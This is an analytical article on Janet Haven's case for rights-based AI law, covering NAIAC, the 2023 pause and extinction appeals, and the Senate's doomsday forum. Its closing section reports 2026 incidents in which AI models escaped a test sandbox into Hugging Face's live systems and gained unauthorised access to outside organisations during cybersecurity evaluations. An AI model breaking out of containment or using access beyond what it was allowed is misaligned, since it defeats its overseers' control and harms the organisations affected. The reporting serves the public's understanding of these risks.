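# Janet Haven on rights-based AI governance and existential-risk policy

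## Janet Haven, her institute and the terms of the debate

Janet Haven is the executive director of Data & Society, an independent nonprofit institute that studies the social effects of AI and automation. From 2022 to 2025 she sat on the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president. She holds that AI law should start from harms that researchers have already documented and from rights that people can enforce. She treats human extinction as one risk among many and does not want it to set the legislative agenda. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) presented these views to a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" and described her institute as using empirical research to reveal the values and decisions behind automated systems.

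### From start-ups to governance

Haven finished college in the mid-1990s, moved to Central Europe and worked in the region's technology start-ups. She told the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2023) that the political opening after the Soviet collapse and the arrival of the commercial web drew her there. Many people then expected liberal democracy to spread more or less by itself. By the early 2000s, when she was living in Budapest, that no longer looked likely to her, and the first technology boom had gone bust.

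In 2002 she joined the Information Program of the Open Society Foundations, a large philanthropic network, and she stayed in philanthropy for fourteen years. At first she funded human-rights and good-government groups that wanted to use technology in their work, for instance to open up media that governments tightly controlled. As the harms of data-driven systems became easier to see, her focus moved to the idea that technology was both a tool for governance and "a societal product that itself needed to be governed". Most of her later argument follows from this idea. She compares AI with food, transport, energy and medicine, which governments routinely regulate, and sees no reason to exempt the technology industry.

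The researcher danah boyd founded Data & Society and launched it publicly in 2014. Haven joined in 2016, wanting to connect its social science to current policy debates. She complained that these debates seldom drew on the experience of people who live with the technology, and that policymakers took its benefits to "humanity as a whole" for granted. She still leads the institute, according to Data & Society's *Janet Haven* page, and in 2024 she became an expert adviser to the members of a United Nations advisory body on AI.

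The institute's method is sociotechnical: its researchers study a technology together with the people, institutions and settings around it. Haven's working rule is that nobody can predict a system's effects from its technical properties alone. The researchers also ask whether the technology suits the problem and what non-technical remedies might work alongside it. Haven thinks American society is fixated on what it can automate and rarely asks what it should automate.

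One example from the workplace is algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, time and score people's work. In a warehouse, such software might set each worker's pace and pass an engineer's test of whether it measures speed correctly. It could still take away a worker's breaks, or leave her with no supervisor who has the authority to overrule a bad score. An accuracy test would not detect these harms, because they depend on the contract, the management and the worker's power to object. Data & Society's Labor Futures program, led by Aiha Nguyen, studies such effects on people who keep their jobs, while public discussion of AI and work mostly concerns job losses.

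In November 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces much of US labour law, issued a memo calling for stronger protection of workers against algorithmic management. Haven says the memo cited the institute's work as foundational. Such memos set out how the general counsel, who acts as the agency's chief prosecutor, intends to interpret existing law. They have much less force than a new statute, but this is how Haven envisages evidence leading to enforcement.

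### Extinction and present harms

In this debate, existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already in use do to people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) distinguish two narratives about the dangers of AI, one of long-term doom and one of immediate problems such as the reproduction of bias.

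Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), writing as White House science officials, listed specific present harms to identifiable people in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*: older Americans who lost critical health benefits after a change to an algorithm, a student whom video-surveillance software wrongly flagged for cheating, fathers whom police arrested by mistake because of facial recognition, and Black patients who could not get a kidney transplant after an AI system underestimated their risk of kidney disease.

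The case for putting extinction first rests on a different argument, which is mostly arithmetic. As Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) summarise it in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, so much is at stake that even the smallest reduction in the probability of a very unlikely catastrophe has an enormous expected value. With eight billion people alive, a policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average (8,000,000,000 × 0.000001), before counting future generations. The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, because human extinction has no precedent from which to estimate it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not dismiss the scenarios, many of which assume a machine with at least human-level general intelligence. But they argue that less powerful systems, including those that existed when they wrote, also belong in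 the discussion of existential risk, so the two camps are less separate than their labels suggest.

In spring 2023 two public appeals brought the risk of human extinction from AI, until then a specialist worry, into ordinary politics. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out on 22 March and had more than 27,000 signatures by early May. Its signatories, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond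 a reasonable doubt".

People tend to forget that, alongside the pause, the letter's signatories asked developers to work with policymakers on new AI regulators, oversight of very capable systems and large stocks of computing power, ways to trace synthetic content, auditing and certification, legal liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research. Their worries ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity. The letter's first footnote cites both *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of large language models, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Haven and her colleague Jenna Burrell answered in an op-ed that asking industry to regulate itself further was the wrong approach.

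The second appeal, the Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, followed in May 2023. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no pause, law or agency. The Center for AI Safety said it wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously. The statement drew its force from its signatories, who included Bengio again, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Legislators now had to decide how to respond to a warning of human extinction signed by three of the people most responsible for building the technology.

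### Rights and risk management

Washington already had two documents on how to govern AI by then, and they start from different places. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* appeared in October 2022. It covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, their opportunities (housing, credit, a job) or their access to critical services, however simple the technology. It sets out five protections:

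- Safe and effective systems. Developers should consult the communities concerned, test before deployment and keep monitoring afterwards, and one possible outcome should be that nobody deploys the system at all.
- Protection from algorithmic discrimination. Designers and users of a system should check it for unjustified differences in how it treats people by race, sex, age, disability and other legally protected traits, and should publish an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured study of whom the system may harm and how, whenever they can.
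- Data privacy. Systems should collect only the data they strictly need, and people should have a say in what happens to it. Continuous surveillance has no place in schools, workplaces or housing where it is likely to limit rights or opportunities.
- Notice and explanation. People should know that an automated system is in play, who is responsible for it, and why it produced the result that affects them.
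- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback. People should be able to opt out where that is appropriate, and to reach a person who can quickly put a mistake right.

JD Supra, a legal publishing service, pointed out that the Blueprint is neither legally binding nor US government policy, although many of its provisions repeat protections in the Constitution or existing statutes.

The other document comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST defines risk as a combined measure of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and organises the handling of risk into four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks down into dozens of smaller outcomes.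 (A revision of the framework is in progress.)

A state agency might consider using software to screen claims for home care. Under "govern", the agency decides who is responsible for the system and how it will handle risk. Under "map", it works out who files the claims, what happens to people the software wrongly turns down, and what the likely benefits and costs are. It also records how much risk it will tolerate, and ends this step with an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Under "measure", it tests the system before launch and regularly afterwards, checking for bias and whether the remaining risk is within its tolerance. Under "manage", it acts on the results by fixing, limiting or withdrawing the system. An organisation may use all or only some of these functions.

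Risk tolerance decides most cases. NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each organisation sets its own, subject to existing law. NIST also warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, and advises organisations to weigh relative risks, impacts, costs and benefits before they deploy a system.

In a hypothetical case, the home-care software handles 100,000 claims a year, wrongly refuses 500 of them, and clears a backlog that used to delay everybody. If the agency tolerates wrongful refusals in up to 1% of claims, the software passes easily, with a rate of 0.5%. Under a rights-based rule, the agency owes each of the 500 claimants notice that software played a part, an explanation, and a person with the power to reverse the decision, regardless of the time saved for the other 99,500. If the agency cannot provide these, it may not use the software,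 even if the overall benefits outweigh the harms. The rule allows for errors, but it sets what the agency owes the people affected by them instead of leaving that decision to the agency.

The contrast is softer in the documents themselves. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wanted protective measures to be proportionate to the harm or risk of harm, which is a kind of weighing, and it qualified the right to opt out with "where appropriate". NIST describes its framework as "rights-preserving" and calls AI systems inherently socio-technical. It also says that where severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them. Haven has named both documents as material that Congress could draw on directly, and her objection is to leaving such safeguards voluntary.

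The difference also matters for the extinction debate. NIST's definition of risk combines probability and magnitude, as does the expected-value argument for putting extinction first. Anyone who ranks dangers this way and accepts the numbers can end up placing a remote catastrophe above a wrongful arrest that happened last week. Under a rights-based approach, the arrested man has a claim regardless of what else might go wrong. The drawback is that a right to appeal or to compensation helps only people who are alive to use it. Against extinction, a rights-based law would have to rely on its preventive parts, such as testing before deployment and the option not to deploy.

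### The advisory committee

Congress created NAIAC through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*, the committee advises the president and the National AI Initiative Office, part of the White House science office, and NIST administers it. Data & Society (2022) said its subjects included the state of AI science, the AI workforce and American competitiveness. The committee can publish findings and recommendations, but it cannot make rules, fine a company or oblige an agency to reply.

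The Secretary of Commerce appoints the committee's members for three-year terms, with a second term possible. Haven's appointment became public on 14 April 2022, and the committee first met that May. She served until 2025 and chaired its working group on rights, trust and safety. Older biographies, including the one ACM printed under its December 2023 interview, still describe her as a sitting member.

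NAIAC (2023) gives the committee's size as 26 experts, although Data & Society's announcement counted 26 besides Haven. People from companies that sell AI, or the chips and cloud services behind it, held a good share of the seats. NAIAC's *Findings Recommendations AI Safety* (2024) lists executives from Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the software firm SAS, along with the founder of Credo AI, which sells AI governance tools. It also lists a psychologist from Rice University and the head of Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit that helped people claim public benefits. Organised labour had a seat too. The vice chair, James Manyika, was a senior vice president at Google and also signed the extinction statement.

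Haven told ACM in 2023 that technical and industry voices were overrepresented in federal policymaking on AI. She got some of what she wanted from the committee, whose first-year report included an extensive recommendation on sociotechnical research. But given its membership, the committee was unlikely to agree on how far rights should come before innovation, and the disagreement became public in 2023.

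## 2023: enforceable rights instead of industry self-regulation

### The reply to the pause letter

Haven disagreed with the pause letter about who should write the rules for AI. In their reply, *AI Harms Are Already Here*, she and Jenna Burrell, Data & Society's director of research, hardly discussed whether six months without new training runs would do any good. They objected that a handful of private actors were deciding the direction of AI for everybody else, and that the letter's signatories left it to the industry to create "their own benchmarks for what passes societal muster". They acknowledged that some signatories meant well, but called the letter "a clever bit of rhetoric". They wanted the government to pass binding rules against harms already happening, and thought the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights would be a good start if it came with "real enforcement power".

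The Future of Life Institute letter supports only part of this criticism. Its signatories wrote that decisions about powerful AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is consistent with Haven and Burrell's position. They also asked for a fallback moratorium, new regulators and legal liability, none of which is self-regulation. One signatory, Marc Rotenberg, was president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. Less than three weeks before the letter came out, CAIDP (2023) had urged NAIAC to "carry forward and implement" the Blueprint, so at least one signatory was asking for the same thing as Haven.

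Haven and Burrell's objection was unfair to the letter as a whole, but it was right about who would write the safety protocols, which were the letter's central proposal. The laboratories were to draft them with independent experts, but without legislators or the people the systems would affect. The signatories' list of minimum regulation also left out discrimination, privacy and any right to appeal against an automated decision.

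Haven's case against self-regulation, which she set out for ACM in December 2023, doesn't depend on the letter. It is mostly about who bears the damage when a product fails. A company that sells a faulty screening system collects the revenue, while much of the damage falls on the tenant who loses a flat or the patient who loses treatment. Without enforcement, companies have "strong incentives to externalize product risk onto individuals and society". Haven considers voluntary good practice essential, but past experience has convinced her that it does not protect fundamental rights or guarantee any remedy after harm. She said government can define which harms society will not allow and make it expensive to cause them.

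Suppose proper testing of a hiring system costs its maker $2 million, and regulators catch one in ten companies that skip it. A company that cares only about money will test if the penalty exceeds $20 million, because a one-in-ten chance of losing $20 million costs $2 million on average. If regulators catch half the offenders, a penalty of just over $4 million is enough. The argument therefore depends on inspections as much as on prohibitions. It is also weaker for the dangers that most worried the letter's signatories, since no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets. For those dangers, the law would have to require tests or licences before any harm occurred.

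### A dissent inside the committee

On 24 April 2023, a month after the pause letter, four members of NAIAC published a statement written for the "member perspectives" section of the committee's first-year report. They were Haven; Liz O'Sullivan, chief executive of the company Vera; Frank Pasquale, a law professor; and Amanda Ballantyne, director of the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions. The four were a small minority of the committee, and none came from a large technology company.

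Writing as individuals in *Member Perspective*, Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) welcomed many of the report's recommendations as answers to immediate needs, but objected that the report had no foundation. They had pressed the committee to build its work on a rights-based framework like the Blueprint, whose values would hold up as the technology changed. They called the report's mere reference to the Blueprint "insufficient".

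According to NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), the committee's 2023 recommendations included a chief AI officer for federal agencies, a pilot of the NIST framework in at least three agencies, shared computing resources for researchers, easier immigration for technical specialists and a government academy for digital skills. These measures might well make the government better at using AI, but they would not have given enforceable rights to a person whose benefits claim an algorithm had wrongly rejected.

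The four wanted Congress to pass legislation, starting with comprehensive data privacy protections for "citizens and non-citizens alike". Next came audits with public participation, and impact assessments that lead to repair for people a system has harmed. They doubted that agency action and executive orders would be enough, given how much money, data, computing power and talent the AI companies had amassed.

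They also said that the report paid too little attention to AI in criminal justice, and that the committee had yet to convene a subcommittee on law enforcement that Congress had required. CAIDP had asked for the subcommittee in October 2022. The four wanted new protections for low-paid workers whose employers use software to hire, monitor and fire them, and an inquiry into human-like AI systems in care work, education, health care, public benefits and housing. They also wanted much more public debate, so that people could see how far the committee's members disagreed and add their own views.

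The committee did change some of this. It welcomed the members of the law-enforcement subcommittee at its public meeting that October. NAIAC (2025) lists four public meetings in the committee's first twelve months and eight between June and December 2023. The committee attributed the faster pace to the changing AI landscape, so the dissent may have had little to do with it. The extra meetings drew few written comments from the public. NIST's *NAIAC Public Comments* lists five for the six meetings from June to October, including one from NIST itself and one from IBM. The only one for the October meeting, Larsen (2023), in *NAIAC Public Comment*, came from the head of the Center for AI Policy, which works to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

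### What Congress already had

In June 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, launched SAFE Innovation, his framework for future AI legislation, and described the Senate as "starting from scratch". Haven and Friedler (2023), in *The Senate doesn't need to start from scratch on AI legislation*, an op-ed for the political newspaper The Hill, replied that this "could not be further from the truth". They found that the framework emphasized competition with China and gave little weight to rights. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, had worked on the Blueprint at the White House, so she was partly arguing for the use of her own work.

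Haven and Friedler drew much of their evidence from research. They took studies showing that AI systems sometimes don't work as a reason for consumer protection before a product reaches the market, for liability and for independent audits. Other investigators had repeatedly found discrimination in education, finance and health care, and a law could begin by requiring such investigations. Executive Order 14091, signed in February 2023, had already directed federal agencies to use their civil-rights powers against algorithmic discrimination.

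The Stop Spying Bosses Act would have given the Department of Labor authority to regulate workplace surveillance. The department could then have made rules about how a warehouse tracks its workers' movements, which the employer would otherwise decide alone. Another bill would have prohibited the autonomous launch of nuclear weapons, however reliable the builders of a launch system believed it to be.

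The nuclear bill fits oddly in Haven and Friedler's case for starting with present harms, since no AI system has ever launched a nuclear weapon. They called such bans "narrow but important redlines". Their approach can therefore address extreme dangers when there is a specific use to forbid. It is less clear how it would handle the loss of control over a general-purpose system, where there may be no single use to forbid.

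They also recommended the American Data Privacy and Protection Act and the Algorithmic Accountability Act as "solid and well-understood bills developed over several years". That long development supports their argument but also weakens it, because Congress had plenty of text to work from and had still not passed either bill. This suggests that Schumer lacked agreement more than ideas.

Haven used the same material when ACM asked her how regulation could keep up with the technology and work across borders. She pointed to existing policy documents, the European Union's AI Act, and members of Congress who regretted having left social media unregulated. These examples show that legislators could start quickly, but not that they could keep up with the technology. The April dissent's call for values that survive changes in technology is a better answer. For example, legislators would not need to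 rewrite a duty to explain a refusal and hear an appeal each time a company replaced its model.

### Civil rights as a limit on tolerable risk

The four dissenters also made up NAIAC's working group on rights-respecting AI, with Haven and O'Sullivan as co-chairs. At the committee's meeting on 12 September 2023 they presented a proposal that started from the committee's own advice. Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach*, reasoned roughly as follows:

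1. NAIAC has recommended that federal agencies adopt the NIST framework.
2. NIST leaves risk tolerance to each organisation, so an agency that adopts the framework has to set a level just as a company would.
3. The level an agency chooses decides which systems it must suspend, because NIST advises stopping those with unacceptable risks.
4. The federal government has a duty to protect civil rights, and it cannot choose a level that abandons this duty.

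NIST's text strongly implies that an agency must choose some level. The claim about civil rights needs more support, and the group looked for it in history. They argued that since the Civil Rights Act of 1866, civil rights have been part of what national citizenship means, as well as a statutory protection against discrimination, and that the government has a duty to protect them actively. The group traced this duty through the Fourteenth Amendment, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

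The group's heavy reliance on citizenship is in tension with the April demand to protect non-citizens too. The group didn't need to rely on it so heavily, because the Fourteenth Amendment, which they quoted in a footnote, forbids a state to deny equal protection to "any person within its jurisdiction".

The working group's paper was "non-decisional", meaning it carried no formal recommendation and did not represent the full committee (NAIAC). In October 2023, however, NAIAC issued a version as its own advice, *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023). It begins with the rule that AI "cannot be used in ways that violate civil rights", and advises agencies working in areas such as housing, employment, voting and criminal justice to set their risk tolerance to meet that rule.

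In the earlier home-care example, the software's overall rate of wrongful refusals, 0.5%, was within the agency's tolerance. Suppose that 80,000 of the claimants are white and 20,000 are Black, and that the software wrongly refuses 200 of the white claimants and 300 of the Black claimants. The error rates are then 0.25% and 1.5%, so a Black claimant is six times as likely to lose care by mistake. The agency would go ahead if it looked only at the overall rate, but to follow NAIAC's advice, it would also have to decide how large a gap between groups it could accept, if any.

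NAIAC offered no number for this, but recommended that each agency define algorithmic discrimination in its own field, give examples, and tell private companies how to reduce the risk. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, had published such guidance in May 2023. NAIAC also wanted regulators to have the money and technical staff to investigate, perhaps in special offices within their existing civil-rights offices. The staff would include sociotechnical researchers as well as lawyers and computer scientists. In the fine calculation above, these measures might raise the share of offenders caught from one in ten to one in two.

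The committee's advice becomes less strict after its opening rule. Agencies "may adopt the best available technology" to minimise the risk of violations, and if that still leaves too much risk they "may elect to not use AI at all". This wording could give an agency a good deal of latitude to keep its software. The advice also concentrates on discrimination and creates no general right to an explanation or to a human decision, both of which are in the Blueprint. Still, six months after four members complained in public, a committee that included executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon formally advised the president that civil rights should limit how much AI risk an agency accepts. Of everything Haven co-signed in 2023, this proposal got furthest inside government, though no agency had to follow it.

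### The committee on existential risk

In the same month, NAIAC published *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), which is two sentences long. The committee wrote that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out discussion of AI's benefits to society.

The part about existing risks is very close to Haven's view, but NAIAC issued the statement as a committee, without listing authors, so it is not evidence of what she wrote. The part about benefits suggests a compromise, since it could win the support of a software executive who found talk of extinction bad for business, while the part about existing risks could win that of a civil-rights advocate. The committee did not say that the danger of extinction was unreal, and its members included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and James Manyika, who had signed the extinction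 statement in May. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive of the committee's work, lists the committee's statement as non-decisional, which gives it less formal standing than the advice on civil rights.

NAIAC discussed the subject at greater length in *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), which presents findings from a hearing its AI Futures working group held on 3 August. (Haven does not appear in the committee's later list of that group's members.) The committee wrote that bias, intrusive surveillance and other near-term risks "have already manifested within society". It listed a growing concentration of power, autonomous weapons and a superintelligent AI that acts against human values among the long-term risks. It reported that experts disagreed about whether any of the risks were existential, how likely they were and when they might arrive. It also thought that many catastrophic risks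 were ordinary ones "taken to their extreme", as when the misuse of AI for fraud becomes misuse for a biological attack.

If that is right, some of the same law could cover both. A rule requiring developers to test for misuse before release would help against a swindler and against a terrorist. It would do less about a system that escapes its developers' control without anyone misusing it. Yoshua Bengio's statement for the August hearing, *NAIAC written statement* (2023), began with bias and discrimination as the better-researched risks. He expected misuse to threaten democracy and national security within one to three years, and thought that loss of control, with existential risk, might come in as little as five, though with great uncertainty.

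Bengio also wanted government, rather than the industry itself, to regulate AI. He called for rapid national regulation, an international agreement, and classified research into defences against rogue AI in non-profit laboratories, mostly at government expense. According to the committee's findings, experts had also suggested making some of the AI companies' voluntary commitments compulsory and adding outside verification, registration and licensing for certain systems. Haven and Bengio, one of the best-known signatories of the pause letter, largely agreed on binding rules but differed over where government should begin. Bengio's "immediate and primary action" was to open talks with China about common standards. Haven and her co-authors wanted Congress to start with domestic privacy law and protection from the harms that researchers had already found.

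## December 2023: the Senate statement on doomsday scenarios

On 6 December 2023 Haven took part in one of Schumer's nine planned AI Insight Forums, at which senators from both parties heard from invited experts. This forum, the eighth, dealt with long-term risks, including catastrophe. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, set aside the first hour for the risks and the second for possible solutions. Participants also submitted written statements of up to five pages. In hers, Haven told the senators that dealing with theoretical future risks starts with "the ways AI is harming Americans now".

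Other participants began with future AI systems. Bengio (2023) opened *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* with the speed of progress, recalling that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the danger of losing control of AI. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) said that the coming general systems were different and that "the same playbook we've used for the last fifty years" would not work. Haven thought the old approach was mostly right and that doomsday scenarios did not need a separate kind of regulation.

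### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and conclusions, Haven's statement runs like this:

1. AI already harms Americans. Haven cited evidence on jobs, water and energy use, racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, and civil-rights abuses in policing.
2. Hypothetical AI threats are "by definition, unprovable and unfalsifiable", and technological forecasts get less certain the further ahead they look.
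3. Politicians of the last century were right to worry about nuclear weapons, because they had clear evidence of what the weapons do. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI.
4. Most Americans worry about AI in hiring, management and health care, and about their privacy. Lawmakers should respond to their constituents.
5. Congress should therefore legislate against current harms first.
6. The tools such laws would require (testing, impact assessments, transparency, human oversight and the option not to use AI) also help people discover new dangers.
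7. Laws against current harms are therefore also the most achievable preparation for future ones.
8. Technical alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, cannot show whether those intentions are just.
9. Congress should therefore give the public a say in what AI is for, and require developers to consult communities from a system's design to its retirement.

Haven wrote that a doomsday situation is, "to be sure, a risk", and that policymakers should take the possibility into account as one of many risks along a spectrum. Her objection shifts a little, though. In one place she objects to focusing "exclusively, or even primarily" on hypothetical threats, and in another to giving them "undivided attention". It is easier to argue against undivided attention, which would leave no time even for a privacy bill, than against putting extinction first.

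The sixth step matters most because, if the same tools catch both kinds of danger, Congress can act without deciding how likely extinction is.

### Evidence and precaution

An open-ended prediction that AI will one day destroy humanity is hard to refute, because no uneventful year disproves it. But it depends on narrower claims that researchers can check, for instance that a model can find flaws in other people's software or mislead the people who test it. In her own best example, Haven praised researchers who tested whether generative AI could create new poisons and bioweapons, and who came to understand better "how such a model might present an existential threat to safety". They could not have learned this if the threat were unfalsifiable in every respect.

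She also wrote that such scenarios are not "tractable safety engineering problems". That was a reasonable view in 2023, but engineers have since tried to break the problem into parts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers intend, into separate claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Early in 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment of misalignment risk inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Such claims can be tested against evidence, whether or not the current evidence for them is good.

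A stronger reply is that the evidence is weak, but that its weakness does not settle the matter. Seven weeks before the forum, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. For the same reason, Price thought, those who want to set aside the risk of extinction carry a heavier burden of proof than those who want to investigate it. He suggested commercial aviation's record, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

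Suppose compulsory safety tests cost $100 million a year and would halve the chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. They pay for themselves if the yearly chance of that catastrophe is above 1 in 50,000 (half of $10 trillion, divided by 50,000, is $100 million). A senator who opposes the tests because of their cost therefore needs a reason to think that the chance is lower or that the tests would not work. A lack of direct evidence is not such a reason, because it is compatible with both a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in 1 billion chance.

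Price was answering an editorial in *Nature* that had called existential-risk narratives fearmongering, and his argument works better against the editorial than against Haven, who accepted that the risk was real. His rule is for deciding when to take a danger seriously, which leaves open what a Senate committee should do next. It also needs some way to exclude catastrophes that are merely imaginable. Price's answer was to listen to experts, though he admitted that major figures in AI were on both sides. He wanted regulators to deal with short-term and long-term risks together. Haven could accept nearly all of this and still want the privacy bill first, but she could no longer justify that order by a lack of evidence alone.

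The nuclear comparison has a similar problem. Governments had clear evidence after the war because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been destroyed. In June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, a group of Manhattan Project scientists led by James Franck warned of an arms race and argued for international control. They did not have that evidence yet, and the government did not take their advice.

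*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article in an advocacy newsletter, draws the opposite lesson from nuclear power, that the United States did not wait for a reactor to melt down before it built an independent regulator. This is only roughly true. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, and its independent successor opened in 1975, more than eight years after fuel partly melted at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. Still, Congress required licenses for civilian reactors in 1954, before the country had any commercial plants, which is a fair precedent for acting on a danger before it has killed anyone.

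### Public concern and the distraction dispute

Later research supports Haven's claim about public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi found that people worry much more about immediate risks of AI than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public engagement with AI governance, found that campaigns about extinction had not mobilised people for long, while concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health.

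It is less clear that public opinion should decide what Congress does. Trippenbach and colleagues trace the weak response to extinction warnings partly to psychology: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to picture such a scenario happening to them. If so, the public's low concern is poor evidence that the danger is low. The appeal to majorities is also odd coming from Haven, because much of the point of basing law on rights is to protect people whether or not most voters share their concerns. A man whom police arrest because of a faulty face match has a claim to protection even if most voters have never thought about facial recognition.

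A related worry is that talk of doom draws attention away from other problems. Haven wrote that the scenarios "should not distract Congress" from present harms, and NAIAC had published a similar warning two months earlier. Hoes and Gilardi tested a version of this worry in three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate social harm, or a benefit, and measured how much people worried about the different risks.

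The people who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but stayed about as worried as before about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public forget discrimination.

But the experiments measured readers' concern, and Haven was talking about legislators' attention. Readers can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but a committee that spends a day on superintelligence cannot spend that day on benefits software. Hoes worded the finding carefully in a University of Zurich release, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". A direct test would compare hearings, bills and budgets before and after the warnings of 2023. Schumer's programme gives Haven's fear little support, since only one of the nine forums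 was about long-term risks and doomsday scenarios, but a list of meetings is weak evidence of what legislators did afterwards.

### Tests, refusal and purpose

Haven wanted Congress to make testing, evaluation and reporting compulsory, and her examples covered both present and future dangers. She argued that developers who had to disclose their data sources would find it easier to keep instructions for chemical weapons out of their models. She also argued that testing before release and a "human in the loop", a person who can check or stop the system, would help guard against both discrimination and AI that hijacks infrastructure.

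Her poison example supports less than she concludes from it. It shows that looking for a dangerous capability can reveal one, but not that an audit for discrimination would have found it. An inspector auditing the home-care software in the earlier example compares the error rates for Black and white claimants on ordinary claims. Chemists testing whether a model can help someone make a poison have to try hard to get the most dangerous answer out of it. A model could treat every group equally and still help someone make a poison.

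The legal machinery carries over: a duty to test before release, inspectors with access, a published report and the power to block a system. That is still very useful, because building such machinery takes years and adding a new test to it takes much less time. But Congress would have to require the dangerous-capability tests explicitly, and would need people who can run them. It would also have to decide when the duty to test begins, because a law about housing or employment usually applies once somebody uses a system on tenants or workers, which may be long after a laboratory has built something dangerous.

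Haven called the power to say no "refusal", meaning choosing not to use an AI system or ceasing to use it. She had in mind systems that testing shows to be unsafe, ineffective or in breach of people's rights, and a federal memo soon turned the idea into instructions for agencies. She also called refusal "an irreplaceable policy lever for those worried about AI's existential threat". A county that turns down screening software protects its own residents whatever other counties do, but a company that decides not to build a dangerous model protects nobody if a competitor builds it. To address the existential threat, refusal would therefore have to bind every developer, and Congress can bind only those within its jurisdiction.

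The last part of the statement is about alignment, which many AI companies treat as the central problem of safety. Haven objected that a system can be "perfectly aligned with malign purposes". For example, a state agency could buy software to save money by denying home care to people who are entitled to it. An alignment engineer would find nothing wrong, since the software does what the agency intended. Haven thought social media had already shown how systems that serve a company's profits can damage elections and trust in government.

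Haven is right that better engineering can't fix a bad purpose, but a system that its developers cannot control can still do harm even if it was built for a good one, and public consultation would not give them that control. Her proposal depends on alignment working, because a community that has agreed on what an AI system should do still has to get the system to do it. She also did not say how a developer should choose when communities disagree, which they will if, as she wrote, humanity has no single "best outcome". She accepted that companies might sometimes have to put public input above their business interests, which goes well beyond most consultation exercises.

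### Break-ins during tests in 2026

In 2023 Haven classed "a hyper-powerful machine that finds and attacks vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure" as a thought experiment. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, in one case reaching several hundred rows of real data.

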